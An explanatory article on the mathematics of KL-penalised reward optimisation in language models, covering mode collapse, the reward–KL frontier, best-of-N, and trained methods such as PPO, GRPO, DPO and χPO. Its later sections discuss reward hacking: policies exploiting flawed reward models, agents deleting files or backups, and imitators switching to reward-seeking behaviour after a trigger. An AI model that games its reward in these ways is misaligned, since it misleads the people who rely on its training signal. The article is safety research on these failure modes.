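In creative writing, verbalised sampling raised a measure of semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so nearly all of the gain for jokes came from requesting a list. The basic version of the method reduced quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

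The extra variety can help train other models. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% without fine-tuning, 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions requested one at a time, and 36.1% after fine-tuning on questions from verbalised sampling.

Their measurements on the Tülu 3 models show when the poems became less varied. The pretrained model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came before training used any preference data, so neither typicality bias nor the exponentiated-reward formula can explain it. Verbalised sampling changes only the prompt, yet it kept the score at around 30% after DPO, so much of the variety must still have been in the model.

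### Correcting for how often an answer appears

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could explain why training collapses further than the formula predicts. They analyse a simple model that chooses directly among a set of outcomes and follows the gradient of the average reward. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its reward minus the current average. They prove that

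rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Suppose correct answers A and B have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the remaining 60% of answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B are both 0.6 above it. The right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.12, so A's lead over B grows even though their rewards are equal. A's larger share then widens the gap further. The drift slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the reward for a correct answer is then barely above the average.

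Having more ways to reach an answer has a similar effect. In a grid experiment, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with the same reward for both. The standard algorithm found both outcomes early but ended up choosing A almost every time, even with an entropy bonus.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only average reward without regularisation, though they call collapse inevitable regardless of regularisation. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model's ratio between equally good answers, and π* matches that ratio exactly. The feedback loop may explain why the runs in the 1-or-2 experiment lost one answer entirely. Removing the loop but keeping the ordinary objective would still leave the base model's imbalance in place.

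One remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which the algorithm estimates from the group of responses it has just sampled. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, and 12 give answer A and 4 give answer B, each A earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B earns 1/0.25 = 4. The total for each answer is 16, so the common answer no longer gets more reinforcement than the rare one. Without a KL penalty, the simple model has a stable solution in which probabilities are proportional to rewards, so equally good answers become equally likely. With a penalty, the result lies between this solution and the base model.

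The team tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of tasks where a model must find as many valid explanations of some data as it can. All the methods used a KL penalty against the pretrained model. Compared with GRPO, scaling raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. Scaling needs groups large enough to estimate the probabilities. With groups of 4, it found only 18% of the valid causal graphs.

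Inverse probability scaling also requires a program that can recognise when two responses give the same answer. In a group of 16 stories, every text is different, so each has an estimated probability of 1/16. The scaling then increases all the rewards by the same factor, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The method therefore suits tasks with a definite final answer better than open-ended writing.

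### Measuring variety under different KL weights

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a benchmark that makes the loss of variety easier to measure. It has five kinds of problem: graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and choosing ingredients for a snack. A program checks whether each response is correct and identifies which solution it uses. The main measure of variety is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions, so a model can't raise its score merely by being correct more often.

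Reward training reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B, across the five kinds of problem and three training algorithms. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards, it did so for as few as 22.

Leading commercial models also lack variety. Seven of them answered 99% of the problems on the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average variety score was only 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.57, although it solved just 27% of its problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at one level, yet eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished commercial models,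 so we can't tell from their results which stage of training reduced the models' variety.

More sampling does little to recover a solution that has become rare. As its probability approaches zero, it stops appearing in the training samples, and its expected contribution to the updates also approaches zero. The team therefore stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training on these examples with equal weight. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, this replay method solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than a standard algorithm without a KL penalty, and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions.

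They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a KL penalty against its initial policy and varied β. Larger values preserved more variety but reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts. The results are averages over the three kinds of problem for which the team could measure the initial model's variety. When the penalty was strong enough to match the variety of the replay method, the model solved fewer problems than it did with replay. But the penalty did better than replay on Python and snack planning, because the initial model already used a wide range of solutions. This pattern is consistent with the formula, since a KL penalty can preserve a base model's variety but cannot make its rare solutions as common as the others.

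## How much reward a given distance from the base model buys

For any KL budget, no policy has a higher average reward than π* with the matching β, however the policy was trained. Plotting the average reward of π* against its KL divergence from the base model as β varies gives the reward–KL frontier, whose shape depends only on the base model and the reward.

β is the slope of the frontier. At the optimum, a tiny move along the curve leaves the reward minus β times the divergence unchanged, so a little more divergence buys β times as much reward. The first nats are therefore the most valuable, and later ones buy less and less.

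### The exact gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the gain exactly. The team, based at Apple, starts from the rearranged formula r = β log[π*/π₀] + β log Z and averages it in two ways. Over responses drawn from π*, the log-ratio averages to KL(π*‖π₀), so

average reward under π* = β KL(π*‖π₀) + β log Z.

Averaging over the base model's responses instead gives the identity that Zhang uses to estimate β log Z, rearranged:

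average reward under π₀ = −β KL(π₀‖π*) + β log Z.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Z:

gain = β · [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)].

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. In the political example with a 90/10 base model, rewards of 1 and 2, and β = 1, the neutral answer rises from 10% to 23.2%. The average reward rises from 1.10 to 1.232, a gain of about 0.13. The two divergences, 0.073 and 0.059, add up to this gain.

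The first term, β KL(π*‖π₀), is the penalty at the optimum. The second is how far the base model falls below the optimum on the penalised objective. Reward rises by 0.132, but the penalty offsets 0.073 of that, so the objective improves by 0.059.

The three-response example, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how the terms change with β:

| β | KL(π*‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π*) | Reward gain | Square-root rule |
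|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.915 | 1.213 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.548 | 4.901 | 1.29 | 1.37 |

When β is large, the two divergences are almost equal, and the penalty cancels about half of the reward gain. When β is small, the second divergence becomes very large, because π* almost never gives response A, which the base model gives half the time. The gain still levels off at 1.30, since no response has a reward above 2. (The last column shows an older approximation, discussed below.)

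### Predicting the gain before training

The identity involves samples from π*, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain using the base model alone. Let w = exp(r/β)/Z, the factor by which π* multiplies a response's base probability. The average reward under π* is the base model's average of w · r. Because w itself averages 1 under the base model, subtracting the average of r leaves a covariance:

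gain = Cov₀(r, exp(r/β)/Z).

In the 90/10 example, w is 0.853 for the left-leaning answer and 2.320 for the neutral one. The average of w · r is 0.9 × 0.853 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.320 × 2 = 1.232, and subtracting 1.10 gives 0.132 again. Shapira and colleagues' formula for attributes has the same form, with the attribute's presence in place of the reward.

The covariance is zero if every base response to a prompt has the same reward, because reweighting identical scores can't change their average. For large β, w is roughly 1 + (r − average r)/β, so the gain is roughly the variance of the reward divided by β. If the base model's responses to a prompt all score between 0.70 and 0.72, the gain is below 0.02 at any β, even if a much better response is possible in principle. Only variation among responses to the same prompt counts. Differences in reward between easy and hard prompts don't add to the gain,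 because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

With a 0/1 reward, the variance is c(1 − c), where c is the base model's success rate. It is largest when c is 50% and zero when c is 0% or 100%. Variance predicts the reward gain well only for small shifts from the base model. At small β, a rare high score can contribute most of the covariance while adding little to the variance.

To estimate the gain using the covariance form, we draw n responses to a prompt from the base model, score them, and weight each in proportion to exp(r/β), with the weights adding to one. The estimate is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The same samples also give an estimate of the divergence, so we can trace the whole frontier by varying β, without training a model.

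In the Apple team's experiments, about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most of the curve. As with soft values, the estimates were poorest at small β, and small sample sizes made the limit look too low. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, analyse an algebraically identical estimator of the divergence. It equals the divergence of the sample weights from equal weights, so for n samples it can never exceed log n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, whatever the true divergence.

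### The square-root rule

Before this exact result, researchers used a rule of thumb that the reward gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed this pattern in 2023, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explained it as an upper bound:

gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π₀)).

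The bound holds for every policy π, not only the optimal one, if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model, meaning that very high and very low rewards are at least as rare as under a bell curve whose width is set by σ. Any reward with a limited range qualifies, with σ equal to half the range. In the 90/10 example, σ is 0.5, the bound is 0.19 and the actual gain is 0.13.

The rule is exact at the optimum when the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) moves its centre up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. Both KL divergences are then σ²/(2β²), so the identity and the square-root formula both give a gain of σ²/β. With σ = 1, a divergence of 2 nats gives a gain of 2, and 8 nats gives a gain of 4.

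For other rewards, the formula with the ordinary standard deviation is still a good approximation for small shifts. The last column of the table uses the standard deviation of 0.78 from the three-response example. The formula's estimates are slightly low at first, then too high once the policy approaches the maximum reward.

Reward can increase more if high rewards are more common than in a bell curve. For sub-gamma rewards, one such class, Mroueh's bound has an extra term c · KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the upper bound at 8 nats rises from 4 to 8. Mroueh concludes that a better alignment algorithm can't exceed the square-root bound, but a base model with a heavier tail of high-reward responses might.

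### Best-of-N: selection without training

Best-of-N changes no parameters, but the responses it returns, each the highest-scoring of N draws from the base model, follow a new distribution, which one can compare with π*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact form when all rewards differ:

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Here F(y) is the probability that a base response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. F(y)^N is then the probability that none of the N draws scores higher than y, and F⁻(y)^N is the probability that all of them score lower.

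Best-of-N can only choose among the base model's responses, so if the base model never gives y, then F and F⁻ are equal and π_N(y) is zero. It also raises any response's probability by at most a factor of N, because at least one of the N draws must produce that response. A response that the base model gives once in a million attempts therefore appears at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, π* can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000.

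When several responses tie for the highest reward and the program picks one of the tied draws at random, the ratios between those responses' probabilities stay the same as in the base model, as they do under π*.

To find how far best-of-N moves from the base model, give each response a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of base responses that it beats. If no two draws tie, the ranks of base responses are spread evenly over this interval. The highest of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1) at rank u, compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging the log of this density over best-of-N's responses gives

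log N − (N − 1)/N.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base model, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives about 1.8 nats at N = 16. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If the base model gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability, best-of-N can at most return the good one every time. Its divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

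The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in N draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Repeats are usually unlikely for long answers, but not for short ones, such as a choice between two options.

Because the bound grows logarithmically with N, a large divergence requires a very large N. Each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats, and N = 10,000 reaches only 8.2. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, writing in the plain style at every token took 149 nats, which best-of-N would need more than 10^64 draws to reach. Best-of-N can therefore pick out the plainest of several drafts without being able to eliminate a habit that appears throughout the base model's writing.

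### How best-of-N differs from π*

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, while π* also depends on their size. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.56 nats. The optimal policy with the same divergence has β = 0.72:

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Best-of-4 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 1.53 |
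| π*, same divergence | 10% | 25% | 65% | 1.55 |

Best-of-4 gives the worst response less often than π* does, but it also gives the best one less often. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would behave the same way, while π* at the same β would give C almost every time.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) relates such gaps in reward to distance from π*. If a policy stays within the same KL budget as π* and its average reward is ε lower, its divergence from π* is at most ε/β, and exactly ε/β if it uses the whole budget. In the example, the reward gap of 0.022 corresponds to 0.03 nats, so best-of-4 is already very close to π*.

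They also prove that best-of-N and π* converge for long responses in a simplified setting. The model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of token rewards. With a budget of δ nats per token and N = exp(mδ) draws, the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

N draws from the base model will typically include any pattern of token frequencies with probability above about 1/N. For sequences of m tokens and N = exp(mδ), these are the patterns within δ nats per token of the base model's frequencies. Best-of-N picks the pattern with the highest reward, so it solves the same problem as π*.

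Real tokens depend on the text before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, so the proof doesn't cover a reward model that judges an argument as a whole. The number of draws grows exponentially with length. A 200-token response with a budget of 0.1 nats per token would require e²⁰, or about 485 million, draws. The theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence could still grow, though more slowly than the length.

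For a single choice among responses with distinct rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar also identify when best-of-N and π* coincide exactly at a finite N. The base model's rewards must have a maximum, and their distances below it must follow an exponential distribution. If the average distance is s, best-of-N is then identical to π* with β = s/(N − 1). For instance, s = 1.5 and N = 16 give β = 0.1. An exponential distribution requires a continuous range of rewards, so a real language model can match it only approximately.

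Other results for finite N are mixed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that the policies become close as N grows, given bounded rewards and some regularity conditions. Mroueh gives an explicit bound for finite N, but for rewards between −M and M it contains the factor exp(2M/β) − 1, which is very large when β is small. Yang and colleagues found much closer agreement in simulations with random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, where the divergence between the two policies did not exceed 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000.

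*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-N stays visibly below the frontier until N is about 50. The paper proposes a softer rule that picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the top one. As N grows, the resulting policy converges to π*, and its divergence from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Phan and colleagues prove that this policy is never further from the base model than π* is, so β limits its divergence from the base model however large N is.

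### PPO, GRPO and DPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used their estimator to measure how close common methods come to the frontier. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. They trained a reward model on people's judgements of which responses were safer. For summarisation, they used a version of Pythia-1B already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and a reward model that also had 1 billion parameters.

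They compared best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, to three training methods. DPO and GRPO have appeared above. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts the size of each update. The team tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings for each training method on each task. These are the largest reward gains, with the share of the estimated limit in brackets:

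| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

The PPO figure for summarisation excludes two runs that the team considered too noisy, the better of which reached 0.214, or 55% of the limit. The table compares maximum gains, which the methods may reach at different divergences. When the team plotted reward against divergence, best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier throughout, while the three training methods were well below it at every divergence tested.

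GRPO is not clearly better than PPO. It reached higher maximum gains, but on the safety task its area under the reward–KL curve was 3.8 to 4.2 across five random seeds, compared with 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO. DPO is at a disadvantage here because it learns directly from preference comparisons, without the reward model used for scoring.

Best-of-N's near-perfect result is weaker evidence at the far end of the curve. The team estimated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt, and the safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, just below the estimator's ceiling of 9.2. At that point, nearly all the weight is on the single best sample, so the estimated limit is close to the average reward of best-of-10,000. Best-of-N is therefore almost guaranteed to match the estimate there, though the true limit may be higher. The match at smaller divergences is better evidence, because the curves estimated from 1,000 and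 10,000 samples nearly coincide there. If the true limit is higher, the trained models fall even further short of it.

Yang and colleagues showed that a policy at the same distance from the base model as π* that earns ε less reward is ε/β nats away from π*. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.3 would put the policy 3 nats from π*. The trained models in these experiments were therefore poor approximations of π*, even judged by the reward they were trained on, which is itself an imperfect measure of quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training may use too few samples per prompt or poorly calibrated rewards, but they did not test either explanation. Best-of-N avoids the shortfall but takes a lot of computation, since reaching the far end of the frontier took almost 10,000 responses, and as many calls to the reward model, for every prompt.

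## Why staying close to the base model does not guarantee good behaviour

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model safe as well as fluent. They reason that if the base model almost never does something harmful, a policy close to it will rarely do it either. This is partly right, but it depends on how close the policy stays, how accurate the reward is and how good the base model is.

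### What the penalty rules out

Take any kind of outcome, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Let p be the total probability of all such responses under the base model and q their total probability under the new policy. Dividing responses into two groups and comparing only the group totals never increases the KL divergence, so

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The right-hand side is the smallest divergence, in nats, at which the outcome can reach probability q:

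| Base probability | To reach 1% | To reach 50% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

The bound holds for every reward and training method. For example, if the KL divergence is limited to 10 nats, a policy can make an outcome certain only if the base model produces it at least once in about 22,000 responses on average.

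Other measures of distance, such as total variation, lack this property. Total variation counts only how much probability has moved, so raising an outcome to 1% adds about the same distance whether the outcome was rare or impossible before. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. Even a perfectly safe base model therefore gives little protection if the reward is wrong.

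The table also shows the main weakness of the KL penalty. Making a one-in-a-million outcome 10,000 times as likely raises the KL divergence from the base model by only 0.08 nats, because the outcome still occurs just 1% of the time. If the outcome is an agent deleting a user's files, 1% is far too often.

The size of the divergence also doesn't show what has changed. In a LessWrong discussion titled *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so the model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating. This fits the earlier point about length, that a choice that takes only a few tokens adds the same amount to the divergence however much ordinary text follows it.

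### When the reward is a flawed proxy

The reward that developers optimise is a proxy for the quality they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimising such a proxy moves a policy further from the base model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the larger model's choices, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against the smaller models.

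The large model's score, which stood for true quality, first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted these curves to the gain in true reward:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak and the policy is no better than the base model. The team chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

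Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve its true reward. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy diverged without steering it towards better responses. The team warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

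The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the measure of true quality.

The exponentiated-reward formula helps explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. The optimal policy is then proportional to

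π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(e(y)/β).

Optimising an imperfect reward with a KL penalty gives the ideal policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact loss of true reward that results, and conclude that it grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

For example, suppose the base model gives a sound answer 99.9% of the time and a persuasive but wrong one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The optimal policy gives the wrong answer 0.3% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. A modest reduction in β can therefore turn a rare mistake into the usual answer. The divergence from the base model is only 0.5 nats at β = 0.2 and 6.4 nats at β = 0.1. The loss in true reward can't keep growing exponentially, because it can never exceed the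 gap between the best and worst true rewards.

A common remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this works if the models' errors are independent and average to zero for each response. With n reward models, the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal policy's shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. If errors of 2 were typical in the example, averaging 16 models would reduce the typical error to 0.5, and the wrong answer would usually score below the sound one.

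If every model overrates the wrong answer by 2, however, their average does too, and adding more models doesn't help. Shared errors are likely when developers build all the reward models from the same pretrained model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments to test these results about proxy rewards and averaging.

### Rare but enormous errors

A policy can make rare responses many times more likely while diverging little from the base model, which becomes a serious problem if the proxy reward has enormous errors on some responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed rewards. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at), however small a > 0 is. They prove that if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have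 an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the base model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then average 1,500. Multiplying the probabilities of all responses in this range by the same factor, so that their total rises from one in a billion to 1%, adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. With a threshold of a million, raising the total probability to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, so even a very strict limit on KL divergence would not prevent it.

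The result is different for a light-tailed reward. If the probability of scoring above t is exp(−t), achieving the same gain through scores above 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 15 nats from the base model, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce that divergence.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base model must have almost the same average quality. The huge proxy reward then comes entirely from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this case the partition function Z is infinite, so the exponentiated-reward policy does not exist at any β.

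The team tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Its scores for sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. The team also used an optimisation method to search for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against heavy tails in those models, though the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts.

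Optimisation can go wrong even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as β falls if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated middling responses.

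Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 already caps it. But a cap can cause problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. An agent that trades shares, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Limited data and a stronger penalty

The reward model's accuracy also depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL budget should grow with the data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can achieve a gain above

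σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the square-root rule. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of those was best could gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)), which is how far the highest of that many draws from a bell curve is expected to be above the average.

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise this limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. If p is one in 1,000, this threshold is 6.4 nats with 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 with 3 million, so a tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats. The absolute figures mean little for real systems, because the model assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise.

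To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward at each M, both for best-of-N and for base-model samples reweighted by the exponentiated-reward formula. With both methods, this peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, while √M fitted much worse. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

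Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that with limited data, KL is too weak a penalty. Their argument starts from how the reward model's errors carry over to a new policy. The reward model learns from responses that the base model produced, so it should be accurate on average over those. A policy that gives a response 5,000 times as often as the base model also gives that response's error 5,000 times the weight. If the root-mean-square error over the base model's responses is s, the average error under the new policy can be as large as s√C, where

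C = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

with the average taken over the new policy's responses. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be small when C is enormous. Suppose the base model gives a response once in 10,000 attempts, so a dataset of 10,000 responses may not contain it at all. A policy that gives it half the time has a divergence of only 3.9 nats, but C is 2,500. If s is 0.1, the average error can reach 5.

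C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it, so they add that divergence to the KL penalty. For the ordinary penalty, log(π/π₀) at the optimum equals (r − c)/β, where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. With the combined penalty, the ratio z = π/π₀ satisfies

z + log z = (r − c)/β.

The solution is π* = π₀ · W(exp((r − c)/β)), where W is the Lambert function, which gives the number w for which w·exp(w) equals its input. The ratio z = π*/π₀ therefore satisfies z + log z = (r − c)/β. When z is small, the logarithm dominates, and low-reward responses still lose probability exponentially. When z is large, the linear term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward.

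With rewards between 0 and 1, the combined penalty limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for KL alone. In the earlier example, the wrong answer that the reward model overrated would appear 0.9% of the time instead of 96%. The penalty for making a rare outcome more likely is also much larger. Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to 1% adds about 50 to the chi-squared divergence, compared with 0.08 nats for KL.

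The limit applies equally to responses that deserve their high scores. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model would solve it 0.09% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 69% under KL regularisation alone. A smaller β loosens the limit but also weakens the protection.

χPO makes a small change to DPO: it replaces log(π/π₀) in the loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips extreme differences. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the learned policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the base model's data covers the comparison policy. The data therefore has to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's guarantees require it to cover every policy DPO might learn, including the bad ones.

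In a constructed example with n data points, DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data with χPO, whereas with DPO the amount of data must be raised to the tenth power.

Huang and colleagues also trained both methods to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how often each model's summaries won in comparisons:

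| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods are almost equal, so χPO's main benefit is that it tolerates a poor choice of settings. Its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell with more training, so it did not fully prevent overoptimisation. The guarantee also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. It covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not mistakes the raters share.

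### When the base model is an imperfect imitation

In all these results, the base model is the standard of good behaviour. But a base model is a learned imitation of people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a model can stay close to the imitation while behaving very differently from the people.

Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy‖people). Suppose people never delete backups, but the imitator, trained on too few examples to rule out deletion, deletes them 1% of the time. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. For a policy that deletes backups half the time, KL(policy‖imitator) is 1.6 nats, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

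An imitator has to assign some probability to such actions, because it can't know what people would do in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study this for Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable learner. It considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express, and gives each one a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of program length.

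For each hypothesis about how people act, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until a particular event, then predicts actions that pursue the reward. Describing the event, the reward and the switch takes k extra bits, so the twin starts with a weight 2^k times smaller. Data from before the event cannot change their relative weight, because both make the same predictions. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^−k share of its probability. A policy that switches to that behaviour therefore has a KL divergence of at most k log 2, or 0.69 nats per extra bit, over the agent's whole remaining life.

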